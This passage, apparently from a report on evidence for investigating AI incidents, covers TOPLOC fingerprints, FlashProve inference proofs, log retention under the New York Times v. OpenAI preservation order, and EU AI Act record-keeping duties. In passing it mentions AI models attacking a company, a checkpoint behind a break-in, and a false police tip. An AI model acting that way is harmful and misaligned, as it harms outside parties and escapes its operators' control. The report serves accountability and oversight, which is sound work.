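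According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic wants to reach an "eyes on everything" state in which it centralises logs of all critical AI development work and uses AI to search them. A central store would make the comparisons above easier, as long as someone checks which systems are sending records to it.

Certificate Transparency avoids much of the problem because browsers that enforce it reject unlogged certificates. A company could apply a similar rule to its agents. The shop's email system could send a refusal only after receiving a receipt from the log, and Anthropic's servers could withhold answers to a contractor until a classifier result existed. Engineers would still want exemptions for testing, and a flag like the one at Anthropic might have switched off this requirement too. The company should record each exemption as a fact with both dates, including the traffic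 it covers and the person who approved it. An as-of query for December 2025 would then have listed the feedback platforms among the exempt systems.

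## TOPLOC and FlashProve: checking which weights produced an answer

A log can be complete and unaltered and still contain the wrong model name. The shop's records list "support-model-2" as the model that refused the kettle refund because the provider reported that name. The provider could have sent the request to a cheaper model, and the shop's log would look the same.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes why a provider might do this. A smaller model costs less to run, as does a quantised copy of the right model, which stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 16. A provider may also redirect requests during busy periods without meaning to deceive anyone. Sometimes one name covers several models, as "GPT-4o" did while Adam Raine was using ChatGPT.

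### Testing a model's identity from its answers

Cai and colleagues tested whether a customer who sees only a service's replies could detect a substituted model. They mostly compared full-precision models with 8-bit copies.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Train a classifier to tell the two models' writing apart | 48.7 to 51.7% correct, where guessing gives 50% |
| Ask the model what it is | It gave its family and developer, but its size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time |
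| Compare samples of replies statistically | With 20% of replies from the 8-bit copy, about as many alarms as for an honest provider |
| Compare benchmark scores | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on general knowledge questions, and its 8-bit copy 77.8% |
| Compare replies word for word with a local copy's, with random choice switched off | No exact match on 100 prompts, even for the same named model |

Cruder substitutions are easier to catch. Earlier researchers used the same kind of classifier to tell unrelated models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy, and larger models from smaller ones in the same family with about 80 per cent. But a dishonest provider can recognise likely test questions and send only those to the real model.

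Investigators are in a worse position than these auditors because they have a few old replies, and most of the tests in the table need new ones. A provider that passes today could still have substituted a model in March.

Cai and colleagues found log probabilities more useful. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gave to each token it wrote, and even small changes to the weights affect them. Few services reveal them in full, and the auditor needs a copy of the model for comparison. An investigator with stored checkpoints could apply the idea to an old transcript without the provider's figures. For two candidate checkpoints A and B, they would have each one read the transcript and add up, over the tokens tᵢ of the reply,

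L = Σ log( P_A(tᵢ) / P_B(tᵢ) ).

If the terms average 0.01 in favour of A, L is 10 over 1,000 tokens, and the reply is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable under A. The comparison works only if the right checkpoint is among the candidates and the investigator has the full input, including the system prompt. A short reply might not be enough to distinguish an 8-bit copy from the original.

### TOPLOC's fingerprints

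A provider can make the check much stronger by saving a little extra data with each reply. In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) propose a fingerprint of the model's last hidden state, the list of values it computes just before choosing each token. For Llama 3.1 8B, the list has 4,096 values per token, which depend on the weights and all the text so far.

1. For every 32 new tokens, the provider picks out the 128 largest values in the hidden states and notes their positions.
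2. It computes a polynomial that passes through all 128 pairs of position and value, and stores the coefficients. This takes 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the 262 kilobytes that the full hidden states would need. A plain list would also have to include the positions.
3. Later, a checker with the same weights runs the model over the prompt and the reply.
4. The checker finds the 128 largest values in its own run, uses the polynomial to recover the provider's values at those positions, and compares them.

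The check is faster than the original run because a model generates text one token at a time but can process a finished text all at once. Ong and colleagues described the check as up to 100 times faster in a January 2025 preprint, but only as "significantly faster" in the conference version.

An ordinary hash of the hidden states would fail because different chips round numbers slightly differently, and one changed digit changes the whole hash. TOPLOC instead compares the values and allows for small differences. In the 16-bit format that many models use, 24.25 and 24.375 are neighbouring numbers, so a gap of that size probably comes from rounding. With different weights, many values differ by far more, and the largest ones are in different positions. At a position that the provider never recorded, the polynomial gives an essentially random number, which counts as a mismatch. The checker accepts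 the reply if the number of mismatches and the average gap stay below set limits.

In Ong and colleagues' experiments, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms, on several types of chip. It could also settle disputes like those over Grok's instructions, because the fingerprints would not match if a company presented an edited system prompt after an incident.

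A fingerprint shows that a model read a text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could have a cheap model write the reply and then run the named model over it once to produce the fingerprint. Ong and colleagues list a related technique as a limit of their method. In this technique, speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. A provider that skipped the rejections would be hard to catch. They also list FP8, an 8-bit number format, as a limit, so the perfect score on precision does not extend to every kind of quantised copy.

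For the same reason, a fingerprint is weak evidence if the provider could have made it after the incident, since the provider could run any model on an old transcript. The shop should receive the fingerprint with the reply, or the provider should put its hash in a log that outsiders watch. The fingerprint for a run of a million tokens, as long as some of the transcripts that METR read at OpenAI, would take only about 8 megabytes.

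The main obstacle is that the checker needs the weights, which anyone can download if the model is open-weight. For GPT-4o or Claude, the checker would have to be the developer or an outsider the developer lets in.

### FlashProve and other proofs of inference

Cryptographic proofs remove that obstacle. *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, published by Anthropic and its collaborators on 2 November 2026, describes a scheme in which a provider first commits to a model and then proves that the model produced each response. The prototype, FlashProve, uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that a calculation is correct. The proof reveals nothing about the secret numbers in the calculation, which here are the model's weights.

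Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that A × B = C, where each table has n rows and n columns. Repeating the multiplication by the usual method takes about n³ steps. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers r and test whether

A(Br) = Cr,

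which takes about n² steps. If C is wrong and the arithmetic uses remainders modulo a large prime p, the test passes by luck with a probability of at most 1/p. A checker doing this would see the weights, so a zkSNARK has the prover carry out a more elaborate version on hidden values that it has already committed to. According to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, FlashProve relies on hash functions to turn an exchange between prover and checker into a single proof. Anthropic says this design should also resist attacks by quantum computers.

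Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. About 17 billion of them are active for any one token, and the prover's work depends on those active parameters.

| Step | Cost, mostly from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
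| Proving replies in batches of 24 | About 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip |
| Proving a single 1,024-token request | About 59 seconds, from Razzaq's figure of 17.4 tokens a second |
| Size of each proof | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads, 21 seconds with one |
| GPU time compared with running the model normally | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

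This is rapid progress. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described such proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference and infeasible for large models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's batch speed, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, reached 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 for a version of Gemma 3. Their proofs are quicker to check, at 1 to 3.7 seconds, and using several machines raised the speed to 1,855 tokens a minute. The firm Attestable has announced 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* noted that as of 12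 August nobody outside the firm could re-run the test.

Proving a reply takes 72 times the normal GPU time, so providers are unlikely to prove every one. An investigation needs proofs only for disputed replies, and FlashProve can produce these afterwards if the provider has kept the prompt, the reply and the weights. The commitment must date from before the incident, and a hash of the transcript should have been logged at the time, outside the provider's control. Otherwise the provider could prove a different conversation.

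The prototype is far from ready for most of the incidents described so far. It handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, and an agent's transcript or a long ChatGPT conversation may have hundreds of times as many. Anthropic also proved a 4-bit version of Maverick, but the speed comparison used an 8-bit one. If a provider committed to one version and served the other, its proofs would be about a model its customers never used.

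There is also some doubt about whether the software is correct. Anthropic's team stated the main security guarantees in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and wrote one verifier in it. Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. The prover has no formal proof, but this matters less to investigators, because a faulty prover cannot by itself make a sound verifier accept a false claim. A faulty prover could still leak information about the weights, which matters a lot to the provider. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy the system.

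Even a working system would cover only part of an agent's run. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proofs cover only the model's calculation in a single inference, so a malicious provider that also runs the agent's tools could invent their replies. In the refund case, a proof could show that the model refused after reading "30 days", but the investigator would still need the policy table to check whether the lookup had returned that figure.

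### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine. The hardware signs an attestation, a statement of which code it is running. Running a model this way adds far less overhead than generating a cryptographic proof. Cai and colleagues found that, for an 8-billion-parameter model on one H100 GPU, throughput fell by 15 per cent with a single request and by less than 3 per cent with 64 at once, which is closer to normal commercial use.

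Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes how such a system could handle Claude's weights. A security chip measures each stage of a server's start-up and reports a hash of the result. A separate key server compares the hash with the approved code and releases the decryption keys only if they match. Anthropic designed this to protect the weights and users' data, and described it as early research. The chip's reports, called attestations, could also help investigators if somebody keeps them. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes public logs of attestations and code changes, which let an auditor check later what ran on a given day.

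An attestation of the code doesn't identify the weights unless the provider also publishes a measurement of them. The customer also has to trust the chip maker and anyone with physical access to the machines. Anthropic relies on its compute providers for data centre security, and according to noze, Nvidia does not claim that the H100's protection withstands sophisticated physical attacks. This is a serious weakness when the company under investigation runs the data centre.

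| Method | Cost to the provider | What the checker needs | What the checker has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | About 8 kilobytes per 1,024 tokens | The weights, the full text and the fingerprint | That the provider made the fingerprint at the time |
| FlashProve | 72 to 94 times the normal GPU time, and 18.78 megabytes per proof | The commitment, the text and the proof | The hash functions and the verifier's code |
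| DeepProve | About 0.3 to 0.7 seconds per token, on small models | The commitment, the text and the proof | The cryptography and the verifier's code |
| Secure hardware | 3 to 15% lower throughput | The attestation and published measurements of code and weights | The chip maker and physical security |

All four need a record of which weights the model's name referred to, made before anyone had a reason to falsify it. A provider could publish a row stating that from 1 February "support-model-2" meant the weights with a certain hash. If it changed the weights on 5 March and announced this on 20 March, a bitemporal record would show both dates, and the shop could see that it had been relying on an outdated description on 10 March. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes it as technically tractable to prove which version of a model is running, and suggests using such proofs to check that the model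 in service is the one outsiders evaluated. This check only works if the evaluation report includes the hash of the weights, so evaluators should record it too.

### Keeping retired weights

A TOPLOC check, a replay, and a FlashProve proof made after the event all require the original weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of later models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists.

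The promise may not cover some checkpoints an investigation needs, such as the early Opus 4.6 checkpoint behind the January break-in and the midway Mythos 5 checkpoint from which Anthropic later resumed training. Neither is clearly a released model or one in significant internal use. A written rule should cover any checkpoint that has acted on real systems, including during a test. Preserving a checkpoint also doesn't give outsiders the right to access it, as METR found with OpenAI's encrypted research model.

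Storage size is a weak reason not to keep old weights. A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a developer that replaced such a model every month would add less than 10 terabytes a year. Keeping the weights usable may be harder, because the investigator also needs the same version of the software that served the model, the same number format, and chips that can still run it. A run manifest that hashes only the weights does not record these.

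Records of the conversations can be missing too. According to noze, Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models for other companies, logs requests and replies only if the customer turns logging on. A customer that never did so would have nothing to check against the preserved weights.

### Why the same weights can give different text

An investigator who restores the right weights and prompt will still often get a different reply. One reason is that the software, by design, usually picks each token at random, using the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token. The temperature setting controls how much the software favours the most likely token, and at zero it always picks that one. Saving the random seed lets someone repeat the same draws.

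Rounding causes the remaining variation. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. When a chip splits a sum among thousands of small processors, the order of addition can depend on both the chip and the software.

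Servers also process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can affect how the chip divides the work, and so the rounding. A reply on 10 March may therefore have depended slightly on how many other people were using the service, which almost no log includes. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change can reverse their order, and everything after that token may then differ. If such a reversal happened at one token in a thousand, a 1,000-token reply would be identical on a rerun only about 37 per cent of the time.

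In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, showed how much of this variation a developer can remove. They sent one prompt to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. After they rewrote parts of the software so that batch size no longer affected the calculations, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten software took 42 seconds, against 26 for the standard version. Repeating a result on different types of chip is harder. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), a survey posted on GitHub, mentions RepOps, a set of operations from the company Gensyn that is meant to give results identical to the last bit.

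If the provider used such software at the time and saved the seed and the full input, a replay should reproduce the reply exactly. A mismatch would then be good evidence that part of the record was wrong. Without such software, a mismatch proves very little, and so does a single replay in which the model behaves well. Anthropic's research model stopped attacking a real company in 5.5 per cent of resampled runs. Someone who replayed that point 20 times would have about a one-in-three chance of never seeing it stop (0.945²⁰ ≈ 0.32), and would need 53 replays for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it stop at least once.

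Investigators can answer some questions without having the model write anything new. When the restored model reads the stored transcript, the text is fixed, so rounding can slightly alter the internal values but cannot change the words. TOPLOC depends on this, and so did Anthropic when it recomputed Mythos 5's activations. For the refund, an investigator could have the model read the transcript up to its decision and compute the probability it assigns to refusing, first with "30 days" in the lookup's reply and then with "60 days". If refusal is almost certain with 30 and very unlikely with 60, the outdated rule is a good explanation, even if no replay reproduces the email the customer received.

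## The court order to keep ChatGPT logs: storage, cost and privacy

Replays, fingerprints and proofs all need the text that the model read and wrote, and developers delete much of that text within weeks. From May to September 2025, a US court made OpenAI keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The case is about copyright, but AI incidents raise the same question of when the need for evidence outweighs a user's decision to delete a chat.

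### What the court ordered

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023 over the use of its articles in AI models, and other news publishers filed similar cases. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs because these would show how often it had reproduced their articles. In January 2025 they asked the court to make OpenAI keep every log. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, refused, but she asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had deleted.

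In an *Order* of 13 May, Wang (2025) noted that OpenAI had still not said whether it would preserve its output logs without a court order. She directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. Three days later, in a second *Order* (2025), she denied OpenAI's request to reconsider. At a hearing on 27 May she said the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025).

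The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most use of the API, through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), it did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero-retention agreements, whose text OpenAI never stores. OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat within 30 days, so of the chats already deleted, the order could save only those deleted since about mid-April. A chat deleted on 11 April, the last day of the conversations in the Raine case, would probably have been removed two days before Wang issued the order.

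The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended the duty by agreement. It is dated 9 October but ended the duty as of 26 September, so anyone reading the court's records in the 13 days between would have found the preservation order still in force. OpenAI must keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It must also continue to keep logs from accounts associated with about 90 website domains that the publishers listed.

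### The sample of 20 million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read some of the logs that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for 120 million, from December 2022 to November 2024, and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then proposed to search that sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats.

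Wang rejected that and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the safeguards she relied on: the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting what the publishers could do with the chats. OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein. Its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) called the disclosure "irreconcilable" with the rule that demands for evidence be proportionate. Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes his finding that Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law".

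In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI states that it complied. The publishers disagree. In July 2026 the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the evidence. They allege that it:

- deleted more than a million of the chosen conversations before handing them over, and substituted others;
- replaced another 731,402 because of a "processing error";
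- applied over 19 billion redactions to the first version, about 950 per conversation, which Wang called "unusable";
- told the court that it could not readily search its logs, although it had built a set of 78 million de-identified conversations by June 2023.

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to accept as established that ChatGPT substantially reproduced their articles. These are the publishers' allegations. According to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026), OpenAI replied that the publishers were trying to avoid proving their case.

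Whether OpenAI broke Wang's order by deleting the missing million logs depends partly on when it deleted them. Her order stopped covering new deletions on 26 September 2025, though a litigant's ordinary duty to preserve evidence continued. A record of each deletion, with its date and the rule behind it, would answer most of this question.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before the company installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November that a ruling on the main copyright questions was still pending. As of early December, the court does not appear to have ruled on the request for sanctions.

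### Evidence against the right to delete

OpenAI argued that the deleted chats could add little because it had kept tens of billions of others. Wang replied with the hypothetical case of a user who finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and deletes all their chats. The deleted chats would then be more likely than the surviving ones to show this use of ChatGPT, which is what the case is about. In June 2025 Stein accepted this as a "permissible inference", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

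Even a few deletions could distort an estimate of how often chats reproduce articles. In an invented example, users delete 1 per cent of their chats, and 10 per cent of the deleted chats reproduce an article, compared with 0.1 per cent of the chats they keep. The true rate is then 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.2 per cent, but a sample of the surviving chats would show about 0.1 per cent. Wang had OpenAI run a test on deleted logs, but the results are blacked out in the public version of the publishers' motion.

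After an AI incident, investigators often need one particular conversation, and a sample of the logs cannot replace it. This strengthens the argument for keeping all the logs, but investigators usually have no reason to keep everyone else's conversations.

The users' argument rests on OpenAI's promise that deleted chats would be gone within 30 days. The users also had no part in the lawsuit. In its appeal of June 2025, OpenAI (2025) called the order a threat to the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. One user, Aidan Hunt, asked to join the lawsuit to oppose the order. According to a report reposted on Slashdot, he called it a "nationwide mass surveillance program" and complained that users had received no warning. TechRadar's *New judge’s ruling makes OpenAI keeping a record* reported that Wang rejected his petition and others like it.

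In a letter, the publishers dismissed OpenAI's concern for privacy as a pretext (News Plaintiffs, 2025). Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, made a related criticism in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, saying that a company that really cared about privacy would not collect all this data to begin with. This criticism of OpenAI may be fair, but it does not weaken the users' complaint. They relied on the promise whatever OpenAI's motives were, and keeping a chat they had deleted broke that promise even if nobody ever read the chat. The narrower duty that replaced the order in September, which covers accounts with a known link to the dispute, seems a better balance. That duty might have been possible in January if OpenAI had answered Wang's question.

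### What remains after a year

The OpenAI rows below are based on its June 2025 post. The Claude and Gemini rows give Anthropic's and Google's consumer terms as of late 2025. Any of the three companies may have changed its terms since.

| Service | How long the developer keeps the text | What it could give an investigator a year later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (consumer), chat not deleted | Until the user deletes it | The conversation |
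| ChatGPT (consumer), deleted chat | Up to 30 days | Nothing, unless a legal or security exception applied |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | As long as the customer's administrators choose, then up to 30 days | Depends on the customer |
| OpenAI API | 30 days in OpenAI's logs | At most, data the customer had chosen to store there |
| OpenAI API, zero retention | Never stored | Nothing |
| Claude app | Up to five years if the user allows training on chats, otherwise up to 30 days after deletion | The conversation, unless the user deleted it |
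| Gemini app | 18 months by default, up to three years for chats that human reviewers have read | The conversation, unless the user deleted it or chose a shorter period |

Companies that build agents mostly use the API, so the records most relevant to agent incidents are deleted soonest. If the shop's refund agent ran on OpenAI's API, OpenAI's log of the refusal on 10 March would be gone by about 9 April. Under a zero-retention agreement, OpenAI would never have kept a log. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want such agreements, but the customer then has the only log. The model developer could still keep a hash of each exchange, computed with a random number that it gives to the customer. The hash would contain no readable text, but the customer could use it later to prove that a transcript was genuine.

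An investigator also needs to know which retention rule applied at the time. Under OpenAI's published schedule, a chat that a user deleted on 1 June 2025 would have been erased by July. Because of the court order, a copy of an American user's chat was still in a locked store in October. If the user was in Germany, OpenAI was by then free to delete the copy. OpenAI says that only a small legal and security team can open the store, and only to meet legal obligations, so an incident investigator would probably need a court's help to see the chat.

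### What it costs to store everything

An agent's software usually sends the model the whole run so far at every call. If each call adds a tokens, the first prompt has a tokens, the second has 2a, and the nth has na. Storing every prompt in full takes

a + 2a + … + na = a·n(n+1)/2 tokens.

The alternative is to store each new piece once and rebuild any prompt from a list of hashes, which takes only a·n tokens for n calls that each add a tokens. For 100 calls that each add 2,000 tokens, this method stores 200,000 tokens, while storing every prompt in full takes 10.1 million. At about 4 bytes per token, that is 0.8 megabytes instead of 40.4.

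Each call can store two hashes, one for the previous prompt and one for the new piece, which add 64 bytes per call, or 6.4 kilobytes for the whole run. When the software shortens the context, as it did twice in the Mythos 5 run, it has to store the shortened text as a new piece. Otherwise an investigator would rebuild a prompt that the model never received.

Amazon's long-standing list price for standard cloud storage is $0.023 per gigabyte a month. At that rate:

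| Contents | Size | Cost per month | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million runs, every prompt in full | 40.4 terabytes | $929 | $11,150 |
| A million runs, each piece once | 0.8 terabytes | $18 | $221 |
| Weights of one 400-billion-parameter model, at two bytes each | 0.8 terabytes | $18 | $221 |

So even the wasteful method costs about a cent per run per year. In Quipu's test, dated rules added only about 8.3 kilobytes per episode. Archive storage is cheaper, at roughly a tenth of a cent per gigabyte a month, but retrieving the data can take hours.

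### Search, security and legal exposure

Searching the records with a model costs far more than storing them. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, having a model read all 200 billion tokens of those million runs would cost $200,000, about 900 times the yearly storage bill. If a cheap text search first picked out 2 per cent of the runs, as in Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts, the model's reading would cost $4,000.

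Compressing logs to save storage can also make them harder to search. According to the News Plaintiffs, OpenAI keeps its logs in searchable tables for 30 days and then deletes or compresses them, and the compression made tens of billions of chats inaccessible. OpenAI told the court that searching them would require a purpose-built system. A small uncompressed index listing each run's time, account, model version and tools would let investigators find the few runs they need and decompress only those.

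Old conversations also attract thieves because they contain medical questions, passwords and business secrets. Users who think they have deleted a chat have no reason to change a password in it. OpenAI put the court-ordered data in a separate system and limited how many people can read it, which protects against curious staff more than against a skilled attacker.

Both keeping and deleting logs can lead to legal costs. At 10 kilobytes each, 20 million conversations would cost under $5 a month to store, but OpenAI says it has spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on producing evidence in the case. That expense might lead other companies to keep less, though OpenAI could now face sanctions partly because of its deletions. The safest course for a developer is probably to put a fixed deletion schedule in writing before any dispute and have software that can suspend it quickly.

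### Tiered retention and incident holds

Under tiered retention, a company keeps the full text for a limited time and a smaller record for much longer. The smaller record might contain the run manifest, dates, tool names and hashes. Investigators can get the complete logs that Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping only until the first period ends.

The incidents already described suggest how long to keep the text. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip, about seven months to find the January break-in and eleven months to notice the switched-off classifiers. A 30-day tier would have lost the text in all three cases, and a twelve-month tier would have been just long enough. Laws also set minimum periods for some systems' logs. Once the text expires, nobody can replay the run or use it to answer a new question, and the manifest shows only which versions took part.

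An incident hold stops the deletion of particular records once somebody reports a problem. Most users' chats stay on the normal deletion schedule, but the hold cannot recover records that have already expired. The Times sued OpenAI almost 17 months before Wang's order, and the order reached back only about 30 days for deleted chats. A hold also needs a defined scope. The list of 90 domains in the October agreement is easy to apply, but it misses anyone who used a private email address. Deletion software has to check for holds each time it runs, because a hold that exists only in a lawyer's letter will not stop it.

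### Redaction and keys that a company can destroy

Redaction hides names, addresses and other sensitive details. With millions of chats, software has to do it, and it destroys evidence if it hides too much. According to the publishers, even OpenAI's second version of the sample hid some of the publishers' names and web domains, which they needed to search for. In an attack like EchoLeak, the sender's address is both personal data and a clue. Giving each hidden item a consistent label, such as "email address 3", would at least show where the same address reappears. Redaction also rules out an exact replay or a TOPLOC check, because the model would read different tokens.

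Encryption with destroyable keys deals more directly with the conflict between a log that nobody may alter and a user's right to delete.

1. The software encrypts each user's text with a key that belongs to that user alone.
2. It stores the encrypted text and enters its hash in the tamper-evident log, with the dates and the run manifest.
3. When the user asks for deletion, the company destroys every copy of the key and logs the date and the reason.
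4. Anyone can still verify the log, but nobody can read the text.

If the customer with the kettle had asked the shop to delete their data in April, an investigator could still see that the agent refused somebody on 10 March after reading row A, and could count the refusals between 1 and 12 March. But the investigator could not see when the customer bought the kettle, so could not tell whether the 60-day window covered it. The shop would also have no way to find the customer and pay them.

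Giving each user a separate key makes storage slightly less efficient, because two users' copies of the same document differ once encrypted and the software must store both. Text that belongs to no user, such as the system prompt, should stay under the company's own key. If it were under one user's key, that user's deletion request could erase the instructions behind other people's runs. A message that concerns two people is harder to handle, because a deletion request from either one also destroys the other's evidence. The dates and tool names that remain after a key is destroyed may also identify someone, so regulators may not always accept destroying the key as full deletion.

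Like the deletion markers in Sharif's log format, the log does not prove the stated reason for a deletion, so the company should have to keep proof of each user's deletion request. It could also split the key with an outside body and delete only when both agree, but that body would have to be trustworthy and hard to hack. An incident hold has to cover the keys as well as the files.

OpenAI plans to add client-side encryption, which would make messages unreadable even to OpenAI. It says automated systems would still look for serious misuse. Users would gain control over their chats, but investigators would then need the user's consent or access to the user's devices, as Adam Raine's parents had.

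## The EU AI Act: required records and rules whose dates moved

A company that sets its own retention period for records can choose one too short for an investigation. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets minimum retention periods for AI systems that it classes as high-risk and requires companies to report serious incidents involving them. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties, six days before the first were due to start.

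High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first is AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit or recognising faces in a crowd. The second is AI that serves a safety purpose in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. A shop's refund agent is in neither group. The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

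### What companies must keep

| Article | Who | What they must do | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls | At least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls | At least six months |
| 11 and 18 | Provider | Write technical documentation, update it and hold it for the authorities | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
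| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents | Within 2, 10 or 15 days |

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a page of its online edition of the Act, logs must cover events relevant to finding risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use. The article specifies log contents only for systems that identify people at a distance, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must record the start and end time of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

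Even with this longer list, Article 12 does not require a copy of the matched watchlist entry, or a watchlist that keeps its history. Suppose a station camera matches a traveller to a watchlist on 10 March, and the police delete the entry on 12 March because it was a mistake. The log names the watchlist and contains the image, but an investigator who opens the watchlist in April finds no such entry and may conclude that the software malfunctioned. If the watchlist were a bitemporal table, the time in the log would be enough to recover the entry.

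For every other high-risk system, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. Article 12 does not mention the weights, the system prompt, the retrieved data or the rules in force. It does not require a recorded time separate from the time of the event, or any protection against tampering.

The six-month minimum covers only logs under a company's control. Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets this limit for providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same limit for deployers. A recruitment firm may have no access to the logs of a screening tool that runs on the provider's servers. The provider may in turn rent its model from a developer that deletes text after 30 days, and Article 19 does not bind that developer. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists the belief "That is the vendor's job" first among common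 gaps for deployers.

A provider can close part of this gap by contract. Article 25 requires the provider and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, also introduced fines for breaking this requirement. A provider could use the agreement to get a checkpoint identifier with each reply, since it cannot supply that identifier for its run manifest itself.

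The technical documentation comes closer to a manifest. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the version of the system, its relation to earlier versions, the versions of relevant software, and a description of relevant changes over the system's lifetime. But Springlex's *Article 11 Technical documentation* requires providers to keep the documentation "up-to date", and people usually do that by overwriting the old text. Article 18, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, does not expressly require providers to keep every superseded version. Without those versions, the description of changes has the drawbacks of a plain change log.

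The two retention periods are also mismatched. Four years after a release, an investigator could have a full description of the system but no logs of what it did. None of these articles requires the provider to keep the weights, so a replay might also be impossible.

### Reporting a serious incident

Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident to the regulator of the country where it happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets a deadline of 15 days in most cases, 10 days if someone died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers may send an incomplete report first and a complete one later.

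The deadline runs from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, which can be long after it happened. The Act would not have covered Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, but Anthropic would have met a 15-day deadline counted this way, even though the police heard about the tip 81 days after the model sent it. A regulator checking compliance therefore needs the date of discovery as well as valid time and recorded time.

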